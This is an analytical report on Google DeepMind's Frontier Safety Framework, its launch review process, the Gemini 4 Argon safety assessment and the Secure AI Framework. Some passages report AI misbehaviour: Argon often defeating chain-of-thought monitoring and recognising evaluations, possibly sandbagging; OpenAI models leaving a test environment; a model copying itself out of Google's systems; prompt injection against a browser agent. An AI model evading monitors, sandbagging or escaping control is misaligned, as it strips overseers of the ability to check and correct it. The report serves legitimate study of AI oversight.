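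*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model on 28 October as Google's "next frontier model" and its strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Carbon shares a version number with Argon, but how the framework treats it depends on whether both came from the same foundational run. If they did, Carbon is a version of the same model and the two conditions apply. If not, it needs a full assessment before anyone outside Google receives it, unless the release qualifies for the exemption for low-risk deployments. The phrase "next frontier model" suggests a new model. Even if Carbon is a version of the same model, Google would find it hard to dismiss a gain in cyber ability, because it could not rule out that Argon was already approaching the cyber CCL.

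### Release, internal use and further development

Google considers a model acceptable for further development and release if it has reached no CCL or TCL. Once a model has reached one, Google's duties depend on what the company does with the model.

| Duty | Release outside Google | High-risk use by staff | Other use by staff | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical capability assessment | Before the first release of a new frontier model, unless the release is low-risk | No fixed point | No fixed point | No fixed point |
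| Deployment safeguards against misuse (CBRN, cyber, manipulation) | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deployment safeguards for machine-learning research and misalignment | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Adequate security for the model's weights | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Security applies at every stage because someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. Deployment safeguards apply only to certain uses because Google assumes misuse comes from outsiders, while the dangers of machine-learning research and misalignment can also arise inside the company.

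Google's examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. The test in version 3.0 was whether an internal deployment was "large scale", but in version 3.1 it depends on what the model is used for. The rule now covers even a small team that uses a model to automate research, and a coding assistant isn't covered just because thousands of employees use it.

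The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported that Google's engineers were using Argon every day to debug software, move large codebases and design algorithms. Debugging is probably ordinary use, but designing algorithms could come close to automating AI research if the algorithms are for training models. In its safety report on Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

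The timing of assessments is a weakness. Google must approve high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a CCL or TCL, but its only fixed deadline for checking whether a model has reached one is the first external release. Before then, Google assesses checkpoints "as appropriate", so staff could use an unreleased model for high-risk work before it has been fully assessed. This is partly unavoidable for the CCL on accelerating AI research, because Google can tell that a model has reached it only after the internal use has begun.

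Deployment safeguards do not apply to further development, which could matter during testing. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* mentions that OpenAI's models left their testing environment and accessed platforms on the open internet. A test run may not count as a release to employees, so the framework may not require Google to use safeguards such as monitoring while it tests a model.

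In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google DeepMind also said it might put development on hold if safeguards were not ready. Google left this out of versions 3.0 and 3.1, but their security condition still implies a pause, since further development of a model that has reached a CCL or TCL is acceptable only if its weights are adequately protected.

### Misuse by Google's own staff

Google considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. It says it monitors for future risks of this kind but does not need additional safeguards at this stage.

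The claim is plausible for most models, because Google knows who its employees are and can discipline them. It is harder to accept for a model without its usual protections, such as the version of Argon without cyber guardrails that Google planned for trusted defenders and its own teams. An employee with permission to use that version could misuse it without stealing the weights or getting around a filter. Background checks and access restrictions help Google control who uses the model, but they don't show what approved users do with it.

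The first version of the framework went a little further on this point. Its illustrative safeguards included automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments, to protect against inappropriate access by staff. Version 3.1 mentions chain-of-thought monitoring of high-risk internal use, but as a safeguard against a misaligned model. Such monitoring might also reveal a dishonest employee.

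### The exemption for small private releases

Google has changed which releases need review. Version 2.0 of the framework required a reviewed safety case only before "general availability", which meant a public release without significant restrictions on users. Version 3.0 extended the review to every external deployment. Version 3.1 kept that rule but exempted low-risk external deployments, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers", from the critical capability assessment.

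The exemption lets Google skip the assessment only if the responsible governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. For a CCL, this includes a safety case. The principle is sound, since testers sometimes need access to a model before anyone knows exactly what it can do. However, a CCL is a minimum, and a model could be well past it. Reviewers who have not seen an assessment would have to judge the release without knowing how far past the threshold the model might be.

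The glossary defines low-risk external deployments as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. This definition does not cover the model or its safeguards. Google first released Argon privately, to trusted cyber defenders, but a version without cyber guardrails is not low-risk just because few people have it. The condition about remaining risk is therefore the more important part of the exemption. Google published a full assessment of Argon in October, so if it used the exemption at all, it did so only briefly.

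### Particular products and companies

Google does not publish a list of the products that the framework covers. The table below applies its definitions to the main cases.

| Case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Covered only through the underlying model | Google assesses the Gemini model, not the app |
| AI features in Search, such as AI Mode | Covered only through the underlying model | The same, if the feature runs on a frontier model |
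| Gemini API | Covered | It gives developers access to the model itself, which is an external deployment |
| Google Cloud customers who use Gemini | Covered | Supplying them is an external deployment; the framework reaches their own applications only through the model |
| Rival companies' models sold through Google Cloud | Not mentioned | Models from other companies appear only as a comparison |
| Open-weight Gemma models | Not mentioned | The framework has rules for open release, but a Gemma model would have to meet the definition of a frontier model |
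| Robotics models | Covered only through the underlying model | This applies if the model comes from a frontier Gemini model; robots have no rules of their own |
| Image, video and music generators | Not mentioned | Specialised models may lack the generality that the definition requires |
| Waymo and Isomorphic Labs | Not mentioned | They are Alphabet companies; a frontier model that Google supplies to them is covered |

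Google Cloud sells access to models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Google's definition compares a frontier model with "other Google models", which implies that the framework counts only Google's own models as frontier models. Staff consider rival models only to judge how much danger a Google release would add, and the text does not exclude rival models that Google sells from that comparison. The developers of those models may well have their own safety frameworks, but Google does not require them to have one before it sells their models.

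Gemma is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists it under "Open models", separately from Gemini. Staff need not assess a Gemma model that is well behind Google's best, although they may check it as a non-frontier model. The decision whether to check matters more than it does for a model that Google runs on its own servers, because a check after release would come too late: Google cannot monitor users or close accounts once people have the weights.

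Under the rule about training runs, the framework treats a Gemini Robotics model as a version of a frontier Gemini model if it gets most of its base abilities from that model's training run. Google would then have to consider whether controlling a robot is a meaningful new capability that changes the risk. But the four risk domains do not include physical accidents, so the danger that a robot injures someone would not by itself trigger a new assessment. In its latest progress report, Google (2026) mentions robotics and AI agents as areas where it looks for new risks, as part of its wider governance research.

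### Assessing models when people use products

Each of Google's published assessments covers a model, as in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the Argon report. According to thezvi, the products that give the public access to Argon are the Gemini app, the API, AI Studio, the coding tool Antigravity, AI Mode in Search and Gemini for business.

There are good reasons to start with the model. An attacker can choose whichever product has the weakest protection, so the model's full abilities matter even if most products limit them. A single assessment can also serve every product. Google tries to account for future products by testing a model with extra computing power and with scaffolding, the tools and software that developers build around it. These tests aim to measure the systems that people are likely to build, as well as the model on its own.

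This works only as well as Google's staff can predict those systems. Suppose Google puts an existing model into a new agent that can operate a user's computer. The agent may be able to do much more than a chat app, but Google's rules base the need for a fresh assessment on differences between versions of the model, and this model has not changed. Google may still test more often or respond to what it learns from monitoring, but it does not have to repeat the assessment because it launched the product.

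Safeguards depend even more on the product. Argon's safeguards include checks that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. In the Gemini app, Google deals directly with the person who types the request. With the API, requests come through a developer's software, and Google may know the developer but not the person using the software. A safeguard that works well in the app might therefore work badly through the API.

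Under the framework, staff assess a model's capabilities but approve a "proposed external deployment", so they could reach different decisions about the app and the API. Google does not explicitly require a separate decision for each product, and the approval step applies only to models that have reached a CCL or TCL. A model below every threshold is acceptable under the framework whether Google uses it in a chat app, a search engine or an agent that can run software.

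## How a frontier model is reviewed before release

A model that stays below every threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework still has to pass a launch review before Google can release it. In this review, experts consider the full range of possible harms, including ordinary ones such as abusive images or wrong medical advice. The review grew out of a company-wide process that Google set up in 2018 to apply its AI Principles. For the most capable models, the framework adds a five-step risk assessment.

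### The AI Principles review, 2018 to 2023

Six months after publishing the principles, Google described a review structure with three groups. A responsible innovation team ran the day-to-day process and made the initial assessments. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, some part-time. Senior experts across Alphabet advised on particular technologies and fields, and a council of senior executives helped with the hardest cases. By then Google had finished more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*.

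Google's *AI Principles review process* describes the steps of a review. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked at research papers and product ideas as they came up. They worked out which principles applied, then analysed the likely benefits and harms with help from specialists in privacy, security and fairness. After a stage for adjusting the project, they decided whether Google should pursue it. The executive council made decisions that might affect several products.

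Reviewers followed precedents, including one on facial recognition, much as judges do under case law. Because Google had deliberately kept its principles general, earlier decisions gave later reviewers firmer guidance. Outsiders could see only the cases Google chose to publish, such as the two in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), so they couldn't tell how consistently reviewers followed the precedents.

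Some reviews had effects beyond a single project. In a later update, Google explained how it had built on its review of academic research into text-to-speech. For another product, it brought in BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, to assess possible harm to privacy and free expression and the risk of discrimination. Google says this assessment influenced the product's design and usage policies.

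As the work grew, product areas took on more of it. Slides by Google on the website of Japan's communications ministry show product areas running their own review processes with guidance from the central team. The executive council handled sensitive cases and technology that might affect several product areas.

In March 2019 Google also announced an external advisory council to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition, 9to5Google (2019) reported. Google dissolved the council the following month, after employees objected to one of its members, and the reviews remained internal.

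Google later made two changes to the process. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that the company made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent after a prominent researcher left. This was presumably Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that Google enlarged the central team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity.

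### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

In early 2024 Google split up its central review team, which staff called RESIN, according to a Wired report based on anonymous sources and summarised in OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. RESIN had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year, including one of Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, had suddenly left the role shortly before the split.

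Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that about 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services. *Google restructures its principal AI ethics group* adds that the team had only about 30 people and that there seem to have been no layoffs. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but did not explain how, and it was unclear who would handle the reviews.

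The break-up did not necessarily mean fewer or weaker reviews. Thirty people could hardly have examined 500 projects in depth alone, so product teams and other specialists must already have done much of the work. But RESIN's main task was to apply the principles, and most of its members now worked for a group with a different main task. Google also lost a central team that outsiders could identify as responsible for the reviews.

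### Launch reviews today

A year after the break-up, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) described separate requirements for models and applications. The requirements for models cover training data filtering, performance, policy compliance, documentation, safety, privacy and security. The requirements for applications depend on the product and its users. An application that generates audio or video must include a way to mark its output as AI-generated, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and one for minors may need parental supervision. Executives with expertise in responsible AI review the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch.

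A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) named Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch infrastructure, centralised expert risk reviews and forums that specialise in applications. The report describes the AGI Futures Council only as an advisory body.

Google DeepMind both builds Gemini models and decides whether they are ready. Its staff know the models best, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also have the most to gain from a launch. Google mentions centralised risk experts only for reviews of applications. People from compliance or trust and safety may well sit on the Launch Review forum, but Google does not list its members.

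Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also has a part in releases. According to an April 2025 submission to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Google, 2025), the council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new abilities and gives feedback while a model is still in development. It then reviews the results of assurance evaluations, which are tests by a group outside the model's development team. Google wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases", whereas the Launch Review forum "approves" them. The council probably advises and the forum decides, but Google has not clearly set out how the two work together.

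Google can carry out these reviews without publishing any evidence of them. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published no model card at first. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had conducted assurance evaluations before the release (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). That may be true, but nobody outside Google could check what the evaluations had found.

### The framework's five steps

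The framework has its own process alongside the launch review. Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" when it announced version 3.0, and version 3.1 arranges the whole process in five steps. According to frontierrisk, many of the elements existed before, but the new structure is easier to follow. Google's staff apply the process to different checkpoints, before and after release, so a model may go through some steps more than once.

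| Step | What goes in | Who decides, as far as Google discloses | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Research, Google's lists of known risks, in-house expertise, knowledge of models' abilities and tendencies | Unnamed staff | Risk domains, threat scenarios, CCLs and TCLs |
| Inherent risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, expert judgement, outside evaluations, data from monitoring | Unnamed staff, with internal and external experts "as needed" | A finding on how close the model is to each CCL and TCL |
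| Risk mitigation | That finding, a response plan, current threats | Unnamed staff | Security and deployment safeguards |
| Residual risk assessment | Tests of the safeguards, threat modelling, scale of the release, past incidents | Unnamed staff | An assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL |
| Risk acceptance | The assessment, any safety case, the security of the weights | "The appropriate governance function" | Approval or refusal |

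To identify risks, Google staff consider the harms its models could cause, decide which could be significant or severe, and develop scenarios and thresholds for those. They continue to look for new risk domains, but reviewers of a particular model start with the four existing ones. If a new model were dangerous in some other way, the launch review would have to catch the problem until Google extended the framework.

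Inherent risk is the risk that a model would pose without safeguards. To measure it, staff rely mainly on "early warning evaluations", tests built around the scenarios from the previous step. One might test whether a model can help with a difficult stage of a cyber attack. Staff can also use expert opinion, outside evaluations and data from models already in use. A model that they place below every CCL and TCL skips the remaining steps, so a dangerous model could skip them if the tests don't reveal everything it can do.

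Outside testers contribute to the review. According to Google, external groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5. Some worked on them full-time and others one or two days a week. Some probed the model by hand, while others built automated tests. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Google reports such results to its internal teams and governance groups, but its description doesn't mention the testers having a say in the release decision.

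In the mitigation step, staff choose safeguards for each danger. Besides the safeguards against misuse described earlier, Google DeepMind mentions blocking jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals, and rewarding people who report weaknesses. Against a misaligned model, it lists auditing, training for alignment and limits on what the model can access. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific measures, because it cannot always predict what future models will need. That is reasonable, but it makes the published list a set of options, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether Google has done what it promised.

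Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards. Staff test how well the safeguards work, for instance by measuring how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks. They may also consider the following:

- how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be
- whether the model might become more capable after the assessment
- whether someone could bypass or switch off the safeguards
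- how many people will have access to the model
- how often similar misuse or misalignment has happened before

Google says the assessment "could take into account" these factors, so staff don't have to consider all of them. Google tests its security infrastructure separately, partly through simulated break-ins.

Finally, the governance function makes its decision. The safeguards are adequate if evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Google gives no figure for that level, and one would be hard to defend for events as rare as a biological attack.

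The stealth and situational awareness TCL has an additional route to approval. Google can accept a model at this level if it considers the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it a serious misalignment risk. So a model able to evade oversight could pass because Google believes it would not try to. This decision relies heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, and a model that can evade oversight might also be good at appearing harmless in them.

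The process continues after release. Staff may update their assessment when they learn something new from monitoring or an incident, and they must send material changes to a safety case back to the governance function. Google says this review might lead to further updates to the assessment or safety case. Google does not mention withdrawing the model, though it presumably could.

### Where the launch review and the framework meet

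The framework requires the governance function to approve the release of a frontier model that has reached a threshold, and the Launch Review forum approves every model release. The simplest explanation would be that the two are the same body, but a specialised group might instead judge the severe risks and pass its conclusion to the forum. Google's public descriptions fit both explanations.

The word "appropriate" suggests that the function may differ from case to case. Version 2.0 gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Different bodies may still handle different risks. The framework also requires approval for high-risk internal use, and it is unclear whether the Launch Review forum would handle this, since nothing is launched to the public.

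The model card also covers both processes. The card for Gemini 4 Argon contains ordinary safety results, which matter for the launch review, and a summary of the frontier safety assessment. Once Google has approved a model, each application built on it goes through its own launch review. Application reviewers can ask for extra protection in a product, but the framework does not require them to repeat the five steps.

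### The governance section and its critics

In the governance section of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". Google's other documents fill some of the gaps that frontierrisk found in this section:

| Question | What Google has disclosed | What remains unknown |
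|---|---|---|
| Who approves a model release? | The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind | Its members, and whether it is the framework's governance function |
| Who can block a release? | The forum and the governance function can presumably refuse approval | Whether a safety team can stop a release on its own |
| What happens when reviewers disagree? | Escalation procedures exist | Who has the final say |
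| Who checks that Google follows the framework? | Google assesses this at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result | Which bodies these are, and what they have found |

Google disclosed more about how it handled disagreements under the old AI Principles review. It said that difficult cases went to the senior executive council and explained when a case would go there. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, although a wrong decision about a frontier model could do far more harm than one about most of the projects the council considered.

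Google could name a role in the policy, such as the executive who signs the final decision, even if the names of committees change too often for a policy document. The Responsible Innovation team lasted about five years, and the councils in version 2.0 disappeared from the text within eight months. Naming a role would make clear who was accountable and whether that person was also responsible for the model's commercial success.

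frontierrisk makes a related criticism about outsiders. Google may involve external experts but does not commit to when it will do so, what role they will have or what information they will see. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The analysis represents one author's view, not GovAI's, and it is positive about version 3.1 overall.

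These details matter more because the framework lacks precise thresholds, which would let anyone with the test results check the outcome. Google relies on judgement at almost every step, from judging how close a model is to a threshold to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. thezvi complains that at the major laboratories "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### Gemini 4 Argon

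Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, along with a post for general readers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the latest version of Argon's card. The cyber defenders who received the model after its announcement on 30 September therefore had it about two weeks before the public could read the full assessment.

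Google found "a significant step up in capability" in Argon compared with earlier Gemini models in the framework's risk domains, so it concluded that it could not rule out the model approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL and the stealth TCL. The CBRN finding concerned biological risks, specifically that information from the model could help someone cause severe harm.

The cyber finding continued a trend. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more capable in this domain, according to ConductAtlas. It is difficult to say how much closer Argon came to the CCL, since all three models could be described as "approaching" it.

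The stealth finding is even harder to interpret, because the TCL is itself defined by what Google "cannot rule out". Google was therefore unsure whether it could rule something out, and it is hard to imagine a test result that would settle the question.

#### The safeguards

Google's main approach was to use several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets past one might fail at the next. thezvi describes four layers:

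- In training, Google filters the data and uses further training to shape the model's behaviour.
- While the model is answering, classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content) and fixed pattern-matching rules look for signs of misuse. Google also uses probes that examine the model's internal state.
- After release, Google looks for deliberate misuse and can act against the accounts responsible.
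- In case the model itself is misaligned, Google monitors its chain of thought and its actions, and a dedicated team responds to warnings. Google also checks the environments in which it trains the model for weaknesses that could reward bad behaviour.

Help Net Security reports that the monitors can stop the model while it is working. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. The company avoids training Argon directly against the monitors because the model might then learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

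Even so, by thezvi's reading of the report, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to. Doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This is somewhat reassuring because the most dangerous plans are likely to be hard, but a simple act of sabotage might not need much reasoning. Argon's ability to defeat the monitoring weakens one of the main safeguards against the risk behind the stealth TCL.

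Google tested the misuse safeguards separately from the model's abilities. Its report includes evaluations of how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN threats and how well they resist jailbreaks. Internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tested the safeguards before the wider release.

#### Outside tests and the reliability of the results

Independent testers helped assess the model in all three misuse domains: CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process that gives officials access to models before release. The Indian Express suggests that Google wanted to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Because the process is voluntary, the government presumably could not have used it to veto the release.

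According to thezvi, Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being evaluated, and the evidence on how much this distorts the results is mixed. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do, a difficulty that affected both internal and external tests. Google's CBRN assessment has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The problem is especially awkward for the stealth TCL, because a model's awareness of its own situation is one of the abilities that threshold describes.

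Google added three broader assessments to its earlier approach. They cover how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of the company's models, and the models' tendencies. Staff combine many kinds of evidence in these assessments instead of relying on a single score. This is sensible because a model might recognise a test, but it also leaves more to the staff's judgement.

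#### The grounds for release

Google justified the release by pointing to safeguards it said it had added in response to Argon's new abilities, to ensure that the model "remains safe to use". The staged release gave it time to adjust them. The model card also reported that ordinary red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". thezvi was not reassured, and with reason, since a pass is hard to interpret without knowing what the thresholds were. Other ordinary safety results were good. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact, fell by more than two-thirds, and Argon resisted most attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions.

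It is less clear which of the framework's rules applied. Google added safeguards, tested them and assessed the risk of losing control, which is far more than the framework requires for a model below every threshold. These steps fit the response plan for a model at an alert threshold, but such a plan does not need approval from the governance function.

When it is unclear whether a model has reached the CCL, a cautious company could treat it as if it had. Google seems to have done this for the safeguards. If it also did so for the approval, it could make that clear by stating who approved the release and which safety case they relied on.

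thezvi praised Google for the length of the report but found much of it frustrating. Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, and some scores came without enough explanation to show what they meant. In several places it compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whichever made the new model look better. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

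These complaints are about how Google presented its evidence. thezvi did not argue that Google should have held the model back, and he did not consider Argon dangerous enough to raise major alarms. Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers when it announced the model, so the safeguards at the wider release probably differed slightly from those on 30 September.

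## The Secure AI Framework and the protection of model weights

Google's safeguards against misuse work only while Google controls the model, so the Frontier Safety Framework also requires adequate security for the weights of a model that has reached a threshold. Google relies on its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and the security infrastructure its products share to protect those weights.

### SAIF's six elements

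Google launched SAIF on 8 June 2023 in a blog post by its cybersecurity executives Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Google called SAIF a "conceptual framework" that adapts established software security to AI. It named risks specific to AI systems: theft of the model, tampering with its training data, extraction of confidential information from that data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads.

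SAIF has six elements:

- **Security foundations.** Organisations extend the protections they already have to AI. Cleaning and limiting inputs, a standard defence against attacks on databases, also helps against prompt injection.
- **Detection and response.** Security teams monitor what goes into and comes out of generative AI systems and look for anomalies.
- **Automated defences.** Defenders use AI to respond faster, since attackers will probably use it too.
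- **Platform-level controls.** All AI tools in an organisation get the same protections. Google does this through platforms such as Vertex AI, its service for developers.
- **Adaptable controls.** Teams keep testing their systems and update models and training data after incidents.
- **Business context.** Before using AI for a particular purpose, an organisation assesses the risks of the whole process, including where the data comes from.

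Google also published a guide to applying SAIF in four steps. An organisation works out how it will use AI, assembles a team, gives the team a basic introduction to AI, and then applies the six elements.

SAIF is not binding. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* contrasted it with Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which showed how Microsoft governed its own work, whereas SAIF mainly explained how other organisations could handle AI safely. The article also found much of the advice familiar from conventional software. That is a mild criticism, since a stolen password is as dangerous to an AI system as to any other. But outsiders can't learn from SAIF how well Google protects its own models.

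### SAIF 2.0 and AI agents

Google extended SAIF to AI agents in October 2025 with SAIF 2.0, which it announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to Neowin's *Google CodeMender can automatically fix security vulnerabilities in your code*, the new version consists of a risk map of the threats that agents create, security features for Google's own agents, and a donation to the industry. Techzine reported that security teams can use the map to find threats in the different layers of an AI system. The SAIF self-assessment gives them a list of risks for their own organisation.

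Google donated the data behind the risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI. Google launched the coalition in July 2024 with other technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to develop shared practices for AI security.

Google's *AI の最前線を守るために*, the Japanese edition of the announcement, sets out three principles for agents. An agent should have clearly defined human controllers and carefully limited powers, and people should be able to trace its actions and plans.

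In its 2026 progress report, Google described how it protects the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a hotel, and one of the web pages it visits contains hidden text telling it to send the user's card details to a stranger. Google has several defences against this:

- A classifier checks every page the agent sees for such instructions.
- The agent can use only data related to its task.
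- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto actions that do not match what the user wanted.
- The user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

Google also pays outsiders who find weaknesses. The Hacker News (2025) reported rewards of up to $30,000 under a new programme for AI flaws such as prompt injection. Earlier programmes had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to Techzine.

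Prompt injection has no critical capability level (CCL) because CCLs describe dangerous things a model can do, whereas prompt injection is a way of attacking the model or its user. A weak model can be as vulnerable to it as a strong one, so a capability threshold would be a poor way to decide when protection is necessary. SAIF is a better fit because it applies to every AI system.

The two subjects still overlap when an agent is powerful. If a model reached the cyber CCL, a criminal could try to hijack another person's agent running on that model and use it for an attack. This would probably count as misuse under the frontier framework, which covers attackers who use a deployed model's abilities. But user verification and account closures would do little to stop it, because the account would belong to the victim. Google would have to rely on the defences it developed under SAIF.

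### What a thief could do with the weights

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within days someone posted them online for anyone to download. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites this leak and a later one from the French company Mistral, and describes at least one of them as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta could not get the weights back, since every downloaded copy worked as well as the original.

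Weights are an attractive target because they contain the result of the computing power, data and research that went into a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost a thief less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

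Someone who stole a model's weights could get around Google's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and user checks run on Google's servers, so they would not protect a stolen copy. The model's refusal of dangerous requests is trained into its weights, but a thief could remove it with further training. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that access to the weights allows the removal of "most safeguards". A model that Google had judged safe to release could therefore become dangerous if stolen, even with no change in its abilities.

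### The recommended security levels

SAIF is general guidance on securing any AI system and has no thresholds. The frontier framework sets a goal for how well Google should protect the weights of a model at a particular CCL, and Google then uses SAIF and its common infrastructure to meet that goal. Version 3.1 of the frontier framework makes this link explicit, while version 3.0 did not mention SAIF.

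The goals come from RAND's scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should stop. To develop the scale, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | CCLs for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, with additions (SL2+) |
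| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Acceleration of AI research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Full automation of AI research |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | None |

Google has no recommended level for the tracked capability levels (TCLs). For these, staff only have to judge that security is adequate.

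RAND also lists concrete measures, called benchmarks, for each level. At SL2, for example, a company keeps weights only on servers and has outsiders review its security. At SL3, it lets staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Google adopts RAND's goals but not these measures, and notes that RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

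The first version of Google's framework, from 2024, described the company's own security levels, numbered 0 to 4, with specific measures such as tamper-resistant workstations for developers who could reach the raw weights. At the highest level, people generally could not access the weights. But Google had not yet decided which level each CCL needed. Version 2.0 set those levels but dropped the list of measures, so it gave less detail about how Google would protect the weights.

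#### SL2+ and its distance from SL3

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL2+ is meant to close this gap with extra measures that "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a round-the-clock response team. frontierrisk counts the higher standard among the main improvements in version 3.1.

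SL2+ addresses much the same attackers that SL3 should stop, namely insiders and well-resourced criminals, but with fewer defences. The main difference seems to be whether one person can access the weights alone. Google DeepMind lists measures to "prevent unilateral access" only from SL3 upwards, so at SL2+ an employee with permission to handle the weights might not need a colleague's approval to copy them.

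Google stops short of SL3 in the CBRN domain on the grounds that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and could not mount a serious theft. However, someone else, such as a criminal group or a disgruntled employee, could steal and publish the weights, and the LLaMA leak shows how quickly the weights would then spread.

An example safety framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, requires security that meets at least the SL3 goals. METR based the example mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warns that it may not fully comply with the law and is not METR's own recommendation. The comparison therefore does not prove that Google falls short of the code, but it suggests that SL2+ is low by the standard European regulators have in mind.

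#### Limits of the scale

RAND's scale measures only protection against theft. It does not cover tampering with training data, and it covers prompt injection only when the injected text makes a system run code. Google also applies the scale to unauthorised changes to the weights, and adds some protections of its own, such as checking training data for signs of tampering.

RAND's scale fits machine-learning research least well. Google admits that the scale was not designed for this domain but calls it the most useful reference available. One danger is that a model might copy itself out of Google's systems. Another is the theft of research knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can be passed on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* addresses this theft with a separate five-level scale. Google expects AI research to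 speed up mainly because of systems built around models, but its recommended levels protect only the weights.

### What outsiders can check

Neither SAIF nor the frontier framework discloses which security level any Gemini model has reached. Google says only that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels, and that it applies security measures before a model reaches a CCL. Its reports on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon did not place any of them at a CCL, so the recommended levels may not yet have applied to any released model.

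Other evidence helps a little:

- **Penetration tests.** Google uses the results of its simulated break-ins to improve its security, but does not publish them as part of the framework.
- **ISO/IEC 42001.** Google helped to develop this standard, under which several of its products are certified. Auditors check whether an organisation manages AI through proper processes. A certificate does not show that a criminal group would fail to steal the weights.
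- **Claims about particular models.** Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", but the improvements it gave were resistance to prompt injection, less sycophancy and better protection against cyber misuse. None of these concerns the theft of weights.

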